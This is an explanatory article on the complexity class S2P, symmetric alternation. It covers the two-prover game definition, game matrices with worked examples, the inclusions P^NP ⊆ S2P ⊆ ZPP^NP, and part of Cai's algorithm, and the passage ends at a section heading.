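# Symmetric alternation (S2P) and one-round games between competing provers

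## The one-round game between two provers

S2P, or symmetric alternation, is a class of yes/no problems in computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time, memory and outside help needed to solve them. A problem belongs to S2P when a fast procedure can always reach the right answer by reading two short submissions, one arguing for yes and the other for no, each written without seeing the other. Ran Canetti and, independently, Alexander Russell and Ravi Sundaram defined the class in the mid-1990s. It sits a little above NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Theorists use S2P to state how far a hierarchy of harder classes would collapse if NP problems had small circuits, and to study zero-sum games whose payoff tables are too large to write out. The same setup describes the simplest form of AI debate, in which two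 AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides after one blind submission from each.

The blog post *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002) compares the setting to a court. The lawyers for the two sides each file a brief with a judge, and neither can read the other's. S2P contains the disputes in which the lawyer who is right has a brief that wins no matter what the other files.

### The definition and the game matrix

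Complexity theorists represent a yes/no problem as a language, the set of strings for which the answer is yes. For example, the language for "is this number prime?" is the set of all primes. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in the input length n, such as n³. Theorists consider such algorithms feasible.

*Finding Irrefutable Certificates for S_2^p via Arthur and Merlin* (Chakaravarthy and Roy, 2008) describes a one-round game between two provers of unlimited computing power, given a language L and an input x. The yes-prover claims that x is in L, and the no-prover claims that it is not. Each submits one certificate, a string whose length is polynomial in the length of x. A deterministic polynomial-time verifier reads x and both certificates, then names a winner. If the yes-prover wins, its certificate y *beats* the no-prover's certificate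 z; otherwise z beats y.

Formally, L is in S2P if there are a polynomial q and a polynomial-time function V, with values 0 and 1, such that for every input x:

- if x is in L, then some y satisfies V(x, y, z) = 1 for every z;
- if x is not in L, then some z satisfies V(x, y, z) = 0 for every y.

Here y and z range over all strings of q(|x|) bits, |x| is the length of x, and the value 1 means that the yes-prover wins. A certificate is *irrefutable* if it beats every certificate the opponent could submit, so the two conditions require that the prover who is right always has an irrefutable certificate. The other prover cannot also have one, because if y* beat every z and z* beat every y, the verifier would have to declare both provers the winner on y* and z*.

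The definition does not limit the computation needed to find an irrefutable certificate, so finding one may be beyond any real computer. The prover whose claim is true can also lose by submitting a poor certificate. The definition treats yes and no answers symmetrically, since swapping the provers' roles and reversing the verdict turns a game for L into a game for the complement of L.

For a fixed x, the verifier's decisions form a table called the *game matrix*. Its rows are the yes-prover's certificates, its columns are the no-prover's, and an entry is 1 if the yes-prover wins and 0 if the no-prover does. An irrefutable certificate is therefore a row of all ones or a column of all zeros. *Search versus Decision for S_2^P* (Fortnow, 2025) restates the definition in these terms, with such a row when x is in L and such a column when it is not. With certificates of 100 bits, the matrix has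 about 10³⁰ rows, too many to write out. Chakaravarthy and Roy work instead with a small Boolean circuit, a network of and, or and not gates, that takes y and z and outputs the corresponding entry. This circuit can be built from x in polynomial time. The verifier in the game looks at a single entry, whereas an algorithm that decides the problem without provers must determine which of the two patterns the matrix contains, using only a circuit that computes one entry at a time.

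### An example in full

Suppose a formula in three true/false variables requires that x1 differs from x2, and that x3 is true if x1 is true. We can write an assignment as three bits in the order x1, x2, x3, with 1 for true. If x1 is 0, then x2 must be 1 and x3 is free, which gives 010 and 011. If x1 is 1, then x2 must be 0 and x3 must be 1, which gives 101. Only these three of the eight assignments are valid, and as binary numbers they are 2, 3 and 5.

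The question is whether the largest satisfying assignment of the formula ends in 1. Each prover submits an assignment. The verifier throws out any that fails the formula, keeps the larger of those that remain, and reads its last bit. If the bit is 1 the yes-prover wins, and if it is 0 the no-prover wins, regardless of which of them submitted the assignment. If neither submission satisfies the formula, the no-prover wins. The five invalid assignments all behave in the same way, so a single row and a single column can stand for them:

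| yes-prover ↓ / no-prover → | 010 | 011 | 101 | any invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| any invalid | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Row 101 must be all 1s, because the no-prover has no larger valid assignment to play against it. Row 011 is also all 1s, but only because the one larger valid assignment, 101, happens to end in 1 too. No column is all 0s, so the no-prover has no irrefutable certificate, and the answer is yes.

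The full eight-by-eight matrix has 28 ones and 36 zeros. If both provers picked their certificates at random, the no-prover would win more often, although the yes-prover is right. The answer depends on the existence of a full line, not on which side wins more often.

If the question is instead whether the *middle* bit of the largest satisfying assignment is 1, the verifier follows the same rule but reads the middle bit. That bit is 0 in 101, so the no-prover is right, and column 101 becomes the only column of all 0s. The string 101 is therefore irrefutable in both games, for the yes-prover in the first and the no-prover in the second. With any number of variables, the largest satisfying assignment is irrefutable for whichever prover is right. The verifier checks two assignments and compares them, without proving that either is the largest. It can rely on the result because the prover who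 is right can guarantee a win by submitting the largest.

This verifier construction applies to much more than formulas. *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* (Hirsch and Volkovich, 2026) uses a verifier that keeps the smaller of two candidates under an order it can compute quickly, then decodes the answer from that candidate. Either prover can send the minimum of the order, and the other cannot refute it.

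Some definitions build that feature in. *Another proof that BPP ⊆ PH (and more)*, by Goldreich and Zuckerman, requires that for every input, each prover has a string that forces the verifier to output the correct answer. A small change makes any S2P game meet this seemingly stronger requirement. Each prover submits a claimed answer together with a certificate for it. If the claims agree, the verifier outputs the common claim. If they differ, it runs the original V, with the certificate that came with "yes" as y and the one that came with "no" as z. Either prover can then force the right output by submitting the true answer with its irrefutable certificate. In this form the provers need not take opposite sides, and the verifier gets the right answer whenever at least one of them submits such a string.

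### Sets of certificates that win together

A weaker object can often replace an irrefutable certificate. Chakaravarthy and Roy call a set of rows *collectively irrefutable* if every column loses to at least one row in the set. The definition for columns is symmetric. Suppose a matrix has rows a = 1 1 0, b = 0 1 1 and c = 1 1 1. Only c is irrefutable, but a and b are collectively irrefutable because a beats the first two columns and b beats the last two.

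The set {a, b} proves that the answer is yes, just as c does. An all-0 column would beat both a and b, and no column does. In general, if a matrix must have either an all-1 row or an all-0 column, a collectively irrefutable set of rows rules out the all-0 column, so the answer is yes. To be useful, the set must be small enough for an algorithm to write down, and small sets of this kind appear to be easier to find than a single irrefutable certificate.

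### Matching pennies and promise problems

Most games fail the definition. In matching pennies two players each show one side of a coin. Let the yes-prover win if the sides match and the no-prover win if they differ:

| yes-prover ↓ / no-prover → | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| heads | 1 | 0 |
| tails | 0 | 1 |

The table has no all-1 row and no all-0 column, so each choice of either player loses to some choice of the other, and the verifier learns from the outcome only who guessed better. Of the sixteen possible two-by-two tables of 0s and 1s, only this one and its mirror image have neither kind of line. In larger tables such lines are rare. If each entry of a 16-by-16 table is set by a fair coin toss, the chance of an all-1 row or an all-0 column is about one in 2,000.

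A verifier therefore defines an S2P language only if it avoids such tables on every input. Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, call S2P a promise class because the conditions for acceptance and rejection are not complements of each other. No general method can tell whether a given verifier qualifies. For any program, one can write a verifier that plays matching pennies on inputs of length n if the program halts within n steps, and behaves properly otherwise. This verifier qualifies exactly when the program never halts, and whether a program ever halts is undecidable.

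Often it is more convenient to allow the bad inputs and require nothing of the verifier on them. A *promise problem*, in the definition that Hirsch and Volkovich use, is a pair of disjoint sets of strings, the yes-instances and the no-instances. An algorithm for it must answer correctly on those and may give any answer on other inputs. If the two sets together cover all strings, the problem is an ordinary language, as Chakaravarthy and Roy note in *Arthur and Merlin as Oracles*. *Promise-S2P* is the class of promise problems that satisfy the first condition of S2P on every yes-instance and the second on every no-instance.

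In the simplest promise-S2P problem, the input is a circuit that computes the entries of a matrix. The yes-instances are circuits whose matrix has an all-1 row, and the no-instances are circuits whose matrix has an all-0 column, so a circuit for matching pennies is outside the promise. The verifier evaluates the circuit on the two certificates and outputs the result. An algorithm that uses a promise problem as a subroutine may query inputs outside the promise, but it must be correct however those queries are answered.

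### The classes around it

P is the class of languages that a deterministic algorithm decides in polynomial time. NP is the one-prover version of the game, in which x is in the language exactly when some certificate passes a polynomial-time check. Its standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. A language is in coNP if its complement is in NP, which means that no-answers have short proofs. The standard example is deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment.

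P^NP is polynomial time with an NP oracle, a subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. The example above is in P^NP because a machine can find the largest satisfying assignment one bit at a time. It first asks the oracle whether the formula has a satisfying assignment that begins with 1, and the answer is yes. The answer for 11 is no, so the second bit is 0. The answer for 101 is yes, so 101 is the largest satisfying assignment. This takes three questions, and a formula with n variables needs about n.

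Sigma2P and Pi2P add a second player who moves after the first. A language is in Sigma2P if x belongs to it exactly when there is a y such that x, y and z pass a polynomial-time test for every z. "Does this circuit have an equivalent with at most 50 gates?" has this form, since it asks whether a circuit that small agrees with the given one on every input. Pi2P reverses the quantifiers, so for every z there must be a y that makes the test pass. Allowing any fixed number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all" gives the polynomial hierarchy, PH, which has NP and coNP on its first level and Sigma2P and Pi2P on its second. The hierarchy collapses to a class if all of PH lies in that class, and most theorists believe that it does not collapse to any fixed level. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no time limit, contains all of PH.

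Three more classes use randomness. BPP contains the problems solvable by randomised polynomial-time algorithms that err with probability at most 1/3 on any input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the error probability as small as desired. In MA (Merlin–Arthur), a single prover sends a certificate to a randomised verifier. On a yes-instance, there is a certificate that the verifier always accepts, and on a no-instance, the verifier rejects every certificate with probability at least 1/2. ZPP^NP contains the problems solvable by randomised polynomial-time algorithms with an NP oracle that never give a wrong answer but may, with small probability, give no answer.

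P/poly contains the languages that polynomial-size circuits can decide, with a separate circuit for each input length and no requirement that anyone be able to find the circuits. We can also think of an algorithm that receives an advice string depending only on the length of the input. The University of Washington lecture notes *Randomized Computation and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* give an undecidable language that constant-size circuits decide. A string of length n belongs to the language if the n-th program in some fixed list halts. Each length needs only one bit of advice, but no algorithm can compute that bit for all lengths.

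Around S2P the known inclusions are these:

P^NP ⊆ S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP ⊆ Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE

Russell and Sundaram proved that S2P contains P^NP and MA. It therefore also contains NP and coNP, which lie inside P^NP, and BPP, which lies inside MA. Cai (2001) proved in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^{NP}* that S2P lies inside ZPP^NP. Goldreich and Zuckerman list the inclusion of ZPP^NP in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy among the simple facts that follow from the definitions.

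Nobody has proved that any step in the chain is strict. The evidence that some are comes from oracles, which are artificial subroutines added to both classes. If two classes differ when given the same oracle, no proof that works with every oracle can show them equal. Russell and Sundaram built an oracle that separates S2P from Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P, but only for machines that use it in a monotone way, where enlarging the oracle can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. *Complexity Class of the Week* reports a separation without that restriction, by Harry Buhrman and Lance Fortnow. Their oracle separates both ZPP^NP and, by Cai's theorem, S2P from Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P.

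### Why the order of play does not matter

In a Sigma2P game the yes-prover moves first, and the no-prover sees y before choosing z. In a Pi2P game the no-prover moves first. The order of moves doesn't affect who wins an S2P game, because one prover always has an irrefutable certificate and could publish it in advance and still win. In matching pennies, by contrast, whoever moves second wins.

That observation already proves that S2P lies inside both Sigma2P and Pi2P. Let L be in S2P with verifier V.

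L is in Sigma2P because x is in L exactly when some y beats every z. If x is in L, such a y exists by definition. If x is not in L, then by definition some z beats every y, so no y beats every z.

L is in Pi2P because x is in L exactly when every z loses to some y. If x is in L, the irrefutable y* defeats every z. If x is not in L, no y defeats z*. The test is V, unchanged, in both cases.

This argument does not prove the converse. When x is outside a Sigma2P language, each y has some z that refutes it, but the no-prover must choose z without seeing y, and there may be no single z that refutes every y. A language in Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P has both a Sigma2P test and a Pi2P test, but the two may be unrelated. Russell and Sundaram considered this intersection unnatural compared with S2P, where one game handles both answers, and took this as a reason to expect S2P to be strictly smaller.

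### Where the definition came from

Canetti published the class in *More on BPP and the Polynomial-time Hierarchy* (1996). Russell and Sundaram had circulated theirs as an MIT technical memo in November 1995 and published the journal version in 1998. According to the Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes, Canetti also defined a variant called Phi2P and observed that it equals S2P.

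Russell and Sundaram traced their interest to a question from the computer scientist Uriel Feige about interactive proofs in which competing provers do not have complete access to each other's strategies. They studied the version without interaction as a first step. In 1995 they wrote that the interactive version still had no exact characterisation.

Both papers also had a more immediate aim, which Goldreich and Zuckerman describe as finding a class low in the polynomial hierarchy, with symmetric quantifiers, that contains BPP. Michael Sipser and Clemens Lautemann had shown in 1983 that BPP lies in the hierarchy's second level, and Volkovich's *Yet Another Proof that BPP ⊆ PH* (2026) gives a new derivation by hashing. Canetti extended Lautemann's proof to show that BPP lies in the symmetric class, and Russell and Sundaram showed that the class contains all of MA.

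## Problems the one-round game can decide

To prove that a language is in S2P, one gives a verifier and shows that whichever prover is right has an irrefutable certificate. For NP, the verifier runs the usual NP check on the yes-prover's certificate and ignores the other one. If x is in the language, some certificate passes the check, and the yes-prover wins with it whatever the no-prover sends. If x is not in the language, no certificate passes, so the no-prover wins whatever it sends. For coNP, the verifier ignores the yes-prover's certificate and checks the no-prover's proof that x is outside the language.

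### Replaying a computation that asks NP questions

A program that decides a P^NP problem can phrase every oracle question as "does this formula have a satisfying assignment?", since SAT can express every NP question. The verifier can run the rest of the program itself, so it needs only the oracle's answers. Each prover submits a full list of them, with a satisfying assignment attached to every "yes". The "no" answers come without proof, because no known method gives a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula.

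The verifier then does the following.

1. It runs the program on each list and checks every attached assignment. A prover whose list fails the check loses, and if both lists fail, the no-prover wins.
2. If the two lists agree on every answer, both runs end with the same output, and that output decides the winner.
3. If the lists differ, the verifier goes to the first question where they do. All earlier answers agree, so the program asks the same question in both runs. One prover says "yes" and has supplied a valid assignment, and the other says "no". The prover who says "yes" wins.

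A prover who gives the true list of answers cannot be refuted. A false "yes" would need an assignment that does not exist, so a rival list that passes the check can first differ from the true list only by answering "no" where the correct answer is "yes". The true list includes an assignment for that question, which proves the rival's answer wrong.

Suppose a formula's valid assignments are 010, 011 and 101, and the question is again whether the largest one ends in 1. The true list answers the program's three questions with yes, no and yes, attaching 101 to each yes. To make the run end in 0, the no-prover can deny that any valid assignment begins with 1. The program then asks about 01, where the no-prover says "yes" and attaches 010, and about 011, where the no-prover says "no". This run ends at 010, whose last bit is 0, and nothing inside the list looks wrong. But the yes-prover wins because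 the lists differ at the first question, where the yes-prover has attached 101.

### Closure under reductions

Russell and Sundaram proved that S2P contains P^S2P, which gives the inclusion of P^NP as a special case. Suppose the program's oracle answers questions about some language S in S2P. Each prover again submits a list of answers, now with a certificate from the game for S attached to each one. The certificate is a yes-prover's if the answer is "yes" and a no-prover's if it is "no". The verifier cannot check such a certificate in isolation, as it could a satisfying assignment, but it can play two opposing certificates against each other. At the first question q where the lists differ, one list has a certificate y for "q is in S" and the other has a certificate z for "q is not in S", so the verifier plays y against z in the game for S. The prover with the true list has an irrefutable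 certificate for q and wins.

This proves that P^S2P, polynomial time with an oracle for an S2P language, lies inside S2P. The reverse inclusion holds because a program can make one query and return the answer, so P^S2P = S2P. This means S2P is closed under polynomial-time Turing reductions, in which an algorithm solves one problem by calling a subroutine for another as often as its running time allows. Closure under complement follows by making one query and reversing the answer, or by swapping the provers. Closure under union and intersection takes two queries. NP probably lacks this property, because a program can decide any coNP problem by reversing the answer to one NP query, so closure would make NP equal to coNP.

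The proof fails if the oracle answers a promise-S2P problem instead. The program may then ask about a matrix such as matching pennies, where neither side has an irrefutable certificate. Whatever answer and certificate a prover gives for that question, the opponent can submit the opposite answer with a certificate that beats it. A prover with the right final verdict can therefore lose because of a question whose answer does not affect that verdict.

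### Replacing coin tosses with two lists

A BPP problem has a randomised algorithm A that reads the input x and a string r of m random bits, and errs on each input for at most a fraction ε of the possible strings. A deterministic verifier has no random bits, and if one prover chose the string, it would choose one that favours it. The verifier therefore combines strings from both provers. Write u ⊕ v for the XOR of two strings, which has a 1 wherever they differ. For a fixed v, as u runs through all m-bit strings, u ⊕ v takes each value exactly once, so u ⊕ v is uniformly random if u is. The strings u and v are called shifts.

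One shift from each prover is not enough, because for any u the opponent can choose v to make u ⊕ v any string. Lists of shifts are enough, as an example with two random bits shows. Suppose x is a yes-instance and A wrongly rejects only on 00. Then each v causes rejection with only one u, namely u = v. If the no-prover may send two shifts and the yes-prover sends three different ones, at least one of the three leads to acceptance with both of the no-prover's. Now suppose x is a no-instance and A wrongly accepts only on 11. Each u gives 11 with exactly one v, so no u leads to acceptance with two different shifts.

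In the general protocol, the yes-prover likewise sends u_1, ..., u_a and the no-prover sends v_1, ..., v_b. The yes-prover wins if, for some i, A accepts on u_i ⊕ v_j for every j. To prove that good lists exist, it is enough to show that a random list fails with probability below 1, since then some list does not fail.

*No-instances.* Fix one shift u. For a random v_j, A accepts on u ⊕ v_j with probability at most ε, so it accepts with all b of them with probability at most ε^b. There are 2^m possible shifts u. By the union bound, which says that the probability of any of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, some u gets through with probability at most

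2^m · ε^b.

If this is below 1, some list v_1, ..., v_b stops every possible u, and so stops every list the yes-prover could send, whatever its length.

*Yes-instances.* Fix a list v_1, ..., v_b. A random u_i fails against it if A rejects on at least one of the b combined strings, which has probability at most bε. All a shifts fail with probability at most (bε)^a. The no-prover has 2^(mb) possible lists, so the yes-prover's random list loses to one of them with probability at most

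2^(mb) · (bε)^a.

If this is below 1, some list u_1, ..., u_a is irrefutable.

If A uses 100 random bits and has error 2^-10, the first bound is 2^(100 − 10b). This equals 1 at b = 10 and 2^-10 at b = 11, so eleven shifts are enough for the no-prover. With b = 11, the second bound is 2^1100 · (11/1024)^a. Each extra yes-prover shift divides it by about 93, or 2^6.54, and it first drops below 1 at a = 169, where it is about 0.02. The no-prover's certificate has 1,100 bits and the yes-prover's has 16,900. The verifier runs A at most 1,859 times.

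The yes-prover's list is longer because it has to work against every list the no-prover might write, while the no-prover's list has to defeat only single shifts. If the yes-prover already knew the no-prover's eleven shifts, it could pick one u at random and succeed about 99% of the time. Lautemann's earlier proof that BPP lies in the second level of the hierarchy has this easier form, in which one player moves second. The yes-prover needs the other 168 shifts because it can't see the no-prover's list. Russell and Sundaram reverse the winning rule, so that the yes-prover wins if every v_j has some u_i that leads to acceptance. The no-prover then has the longer list, with m² shifts to the yes-prover's m.

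The second bound is useful only if bε is below 1, and an error of 1/3 is too large for that. With 100 random bits the no-prover would need 64 shifts, which makes bε 64/3. The algorithm therefore first has to be changed to run several times and return the majority answer. By the calculation in the University of Washington notes, an algorithm that is right with probability 1/2 + δ needs at most k/δ² runs to reduce the error to 2^-k, which is 36k runs when it is right two times in three. If one run uses m₀ random bits, the repeated algorithm uses 36k·m₀, and the first bound requires b to exceed 36m₀, whatever k is. So b can stay fixed while ε shrinks, and a k not much larger than log₂(36m₀) makes bε small enough.

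### Adding a prover's message

In an MA problem, the prover sends the randomised verifier a message w of ℓ bits. In the one-round game, the yes-prover includes w in its certificate along with its shifts, and the rule stays the same. On a yes-instance, the yes-prover sends a good message and the second bound applies unchanged. On a no-instance, the no-prover's list must stop every combination of a message and a shift, so the first bound becomes 2^(ℓ+m) · ε^b. With ℓ = 200 and the earlier figures for m and ε, b rises from 11 to 31 and a from 169 to 615.

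For MA as usually defined there is a shorter protocol. On a yes-instance, a good message w makes the verifier accept on every random string, so the yes-prover can send w alone, without shifts. The no-prover sends b random strings v_1, ..., v_b, and the yes-prover wins if w passes on all of them. On a no-instance, a given w passes on one random string with probability at most 1/2, so the probability that some w passes on all b strings is at most 2^ℓ · 2^-b. This is 1/2 when b = ℓ + 1, so a 200-bit message requires 201 strings. The verifier's error need not be reduced first. Goldreich and Zuckerman proved that MA stays the same if the verifier may also err on yes-instances, so the protocol covers that case too. Since BPP is contained in MA, the protocol also gives a second proof for BPP.

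The shorter protocol can be described by a matrix whose rows are messages and whose columns are random strings. On a no-instance, there may be no single column that rejects every message, but there is always a list of 201 columns that together do. Combined into one certificate, these columns are irrefutable in a new game.

Russell and Sundaram proved a more general result that implies both. S2P does not grow if its verifier may toss coins after receiving the two certificates and err with small probability when the right prover plays well, because the provers can add lists of shifts to their original certificates. Another proof of MA ⊆ S2P uses approximate values of zero-sum games.

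### One question to an NP oracle

Algorithms that combine random choices with an NP oracle are harder to simulate. In the shift protocol, the random string is u ⊕ v, which neither prover knows while writing, so neither can attach satisfying assignments for the questions the algorithm will ask on that string. Whether all of ZPP^NP lies in S2P is open. Cai and Chakaravarthy (2006), in *On zero error algorithms having oracle access to one query*, proved the containment for algorithms that ask only one question per run. Chang and Purini, in *Amplifying ZPPSAT[1] and the Two Queries Problem*, point out that the result assumes the algorithm gives an answer with probability at least 1/2 plus one over a polynomial.

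A protocol that decides the same language as such an algorithm shows the role of the 1/2. The algorithm picks a random string r, computes a formula from x and r, asks the oracle whether the formula is satisfiable, and outputs "accept", "reject" or "don't know". It never gives a wrong verdict. So if the formula for some r is satisfiable and the reply "yes" leads to "accept", then r and a satisfying assignment together prove that x is in the language. Each prover may submit a proof of this kind for its own side, and a valid proof wins. If neither prover submits a valid proof, the verifier treats the oracle's reply as "no" on every r and uses lists of shifts to decide whether most strings then lead to acceptance.

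Suppose x is in the language but no such proof exists. Whenever the algorithm accepts using the oracle's true reply, that reply must be "no", because a "yes" would have supplied a proof. The algorithm accepts on more than half of the strings, so it still accepts on more than half when the verifier assumes the reply "no". By the same reasoning, if x is outside the language and the no-prover has no proof, the algorithm rejects on more than half under the same assumption. The runs that assume "no" are therefore a BPP algorithm that makes no oracle queries, so no prover has to attach an assignment to them.

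If the algorithm gave an answer only a quarter of the time, the runs with an assumed "no" could look the same on yes-instances and no-instances. The usual remedy is to repeat the algorithm, but t runs ask t questions. Chang and Purini showed how to combine the questions of many runs into one. Their method raises a success probability of 1/2 plus one over a polynomial to almost 1, but raises one over a polynomial only to 1/4. Watson (2018), in *Amplification with One NP Oracle Query*, determined the full extent of possible amplification, up to the limits of proofs that work relative to every oracle.

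Cai and Chakaravarthy also observed that the one-question class contains BPP. Improving the upper bound on that class from S2P to P^NP would therefore resolve the long-standing open problem of whether BPP is in P^NP.

### Contests with at most one winner

Most of these results concern whole classes, and for years S2P had few known natural members that were not already in a smaller class. Gilboa, Goldberg and colleagues found several in *Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in Σ_2^P* (2025). They are among the *unambiguous* problems in Sigma2P, which never have more than one solution.

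One of these problems is about dividing people into groups. Each person gives every other person a positive or negative score, and values a division at the total score he or she gave to the others in the same group. To compare two divisions, everyone votes for the one he or she values more and abstains if they are equal. A division is *strongly popular* if it wins the vote against every other division. There can be at most one, since two divisions cannot each beat the other. The problem is to decide whether a strongly popular division exists. Twenty people can be divided in about 5 × 10¹³ ways, so trying every division soon becomes infeasible. Before 2025 the best known upper bound was Sigma2P, which follows directly from the form of the question.

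The yes-prover names a division that it claims is strongly popular. The no-prover must write a refutation without knowing which division that will be. Majority votes can run in circles, so there may be no single division that refutes every claim. The same difficulty arises in rock, paper, scissors with a fourth move that loses to the other three. Each of the four moves loses to rock, paper or scissors, so those three together refute any claim that a move beats all the others, but no single move refutes every such claim.

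In general the no-prover sends a short list such that every division fails to beat some other division on the list. A lemma of Paul Erdős guarantees that a short list exists. In any contest where everyone meets everyone, some contestant beats or ties at least half of the others, because the average contestant does. The proof puts that contestant on the list, crosses off everyone it beats or ties, and repeats this among those who remain, roughly halving their number each time. When only one is left, it is not an overall winner, so some other contestant beats or ties it, and that contestant completes the list. With N contestants the list has at most log₂ N entries, rounded up, plus one, which is 47 for the divisions of twenty people. The verifier holds a vote between the yes-prover's division and each of the 47, skipping that division if it is on the list. The yes-prover wins if its division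 wins all of these votes.

Gilboa and colleagues treat the contests in general. In their class PTW the input is a circuit that compares any two of 2ⁿ contestants, and the question is whether one beats all the others. They remove ties first by adding extra contestants, whereas the argument above keeps them. In the subclass PCW a majority vote decides each comparison, with polynomially many voters, each given by a circuit. They proved that

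P^NP ⊆ PCW ⊆ PTW ⊆ S2P.

Deciding whether a strongly popular division exists is complete for PCW, so every problem in PCW reduces to it. Another PCW-complete problem is deciding whether some die, in a large family given by a weighted graph, is more likely to roll higher than lower against each of the others. If the candidates had a linear ranking, binary search with an NP oracle would find the winner, putting the problem in P^NP. That method fails when no such ranking exists, but the problem need not be harder. With two voters, wins cannot form a cycle, but one candidate can tie with two others even though one of those beats the other, so no ranking fits all the results. Gilboa and colleagues showed that deciding whether a two-voter contest has a winner is still complete for P^NP.

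In PMA, another of their classes, uniqueness follows from counting edges. The input describes a graph with edges between a set X and a set Y and fewer than 2|Y| edges in all, and the question is whether some x in X has an edge to every y in Y. At most one x can, since two would need 2|Y| edges in total. Gilboa and colleagues placed PMA in S2P as well. The yes-prover names x, and the no-prover sends a list of vertices in Y and wins if x lacks an edge to one of them. At most three vertices in X can have edges to more than half of Y, since four would need more than 2|Y| edges. On a no-instance, each of those three lacks an edge to some y, and the no-prover lists one such y for each. Every other x lacks edges to at least half of Y, so if X has 2ⁿ vertices, n + 1 random members of Y include a non-neighbor of every such x with probability at least 1/2. A list of n + 4 vertices is therefore always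 enough.

If a division only has to avoid losing, rather than beat every other division, several can qualify. Deciding whether one exists is then complete for Sigma2P, according to earlier work that Gilboa and colleagues cite. The halving argument fails because a tie no longer counts against a candidate. Ties may be so common that each contestant on the list defeats only a few others, so a short list may leave some contestants undefeated by anyone on it.

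### What a protocol cannot rule out

Giving a protocol for a problem proves that it is in S2P, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it lies outside the class, which would require ruling out every polynomial-time verifier. For example, AM resembles MA, except that the prover sees the random string before writing its message. The shift protocol fails for AM because the yes-prover would have to answer u ⊕ v before seeing v. This rules out only that protocol, and Gilboa and colleagues report that no comparison is known between S2P and coAM, the class of complements of AM problems.

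The protocols do not even show that S2P is larger than P. They would all remain correct if P equalled NP, in which case the whole polynomial hierarchy, including S2P, would collapse to P. Gilboa and colleagues give an oracle that separates both PTW and S2P from P^NP. An upper bound on S2P instead requires an algorithm that handles every S2P game, using no information about the verifier except that each matrix has a full row or a full column.

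## Cai's proof that S2P lies in ZPP^NP

An NP oracle can answer parts of the question of whether a game matrix has an all-1 row or an all-0 column. It can tell whether a given row is all 1s, because a single column that beats the row proves it is not. It can also tell whether some row beats every column on a short list, because the verifier can quickly check one row against the whole list. But whether some row beats every column in the matrix is a Sigma2P question, because it combines a search over all rows with a check over all columns, and nobody knows how to reduce it to one NP question.

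Cai's algorithm uses only the two easier kinds of question and connects them by random sampling. Cai circulated it as a technical report in April 2001 and published the journal version, *S2p is subset of ZPPNP*, in 2007.

### The algorithm

Let x be the input, and suppose both provers' certificates have n bits. The algorithm keeps a list of rows, initially empty. A column is *unbeaten* if no row on the list beats it. Each round has four steps.

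1. Ask the oracle whether an unbeaten column exists, meaning a z with V(x, y, z) = 0 for every y on the list. If there is none, stop and answer yes.
2. Draw s columns uniformly at random from the unbeaten ones, allowing repeats.
3. Ask the oracle whether some row beats all s sampled columns. If there is none, stop and answer no.
4. Otherwise find such a row, one bit at a time, with n more questions. Add it to the list and start the next round.

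If an unbeaten column remains after n + 1 rounds have each added a row, the algorithm reports failure. The questions in steps 1 and 3 are NP questions because the list and the sample stay short, so a polynomial-time program can check any proposed answer. Step 2 draws from the unbeaten columns, and there may be far too many of these to list. For now, we assume that the algorithm can draw from them uniformly.

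### Why neither answer can be wrong

Suppose the algorithm answers yes because every column is beaten by at least one row on its list. The rows on the list are then collectively irrefutable, so there is no all-0 column and the correct answer is yes.

Now suppose the algorithm answers no because no row beats every sampled column, which makes the sampled columns collectively irrefutable for the no-prover. An all-1 row would beat all of them, so the matrix has no such row and the correct answer is no.

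Neither argument depends on how the algorithm chose the sample. An unlucky sample, or even one picked by an adversary, can make the algorithm run longer or report failure but can't make it give a wrong answer, so the algorithm has the zero-error property that ZPP^NP requires.

The list or the sample also serves as evidence for the answer, and anyone with an NP oracle can check it with one question.

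### Two runs by hand

In the following matrix, the yes-prover has four certificates, a to d, and the no-prover has eight, numbered 1 to 8. Row d is all 1s, so the correct answer is yes.

| yes-prover ↓ / no-prover → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
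| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the algorithm draws two columns per round, and its search returns the alphabetically first row that beats both. At the start all eight columns are unbeaten. If it first draws columns 2 and 5, row a beats both and joins the list, which leaves columns 6, 7 and 8 unbeaten. If it next draws 6 and 7, row a loses to both and row b beats both, so b joins the list and only column 8 is left. Both draws in the third round must be column 8, and row c joins the list as the first row that beats it. No column is now unbeaten, so the algorithm answers yes without having found row d, the only irrefutable certificate in the matrix.

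If the algorithm had drawn columns 1 and 7 first, it would have made less progress, because the first row that beats both is c, which beats only three of the eight columns. The list would still be a correct record of what the algorithm has ruled out, and later rounds can deal with the remaining columns. For example, drawing columns 2 and 3 next would add row a, leaving only column 6, which row b beats.

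Now suppose that row c's entry in column 8 and row d's entries in columns 5 and 8 change from 1 to 0. Column 8 is then all 0s, so the correct answer is no. Suppose the algorithm first draws columns 5 and 6. Neither is irrefutable, since row a beats column 5 and row b beats column 6. But row a is the only row that beats column 5, and it loses to column 6, so no row beats both. The algorithm therefore answers no in the first round, without having looked at column 8.

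If the first draws had been 2 and 5, followed by 6 and 7, the algorithm would still have added a and b. Column 8 would then have been the only unbeaten column, so the third sample would have consisted of column 8 alone. Since no row beats column 8, the answer would again have been no.

### Why the list stays short

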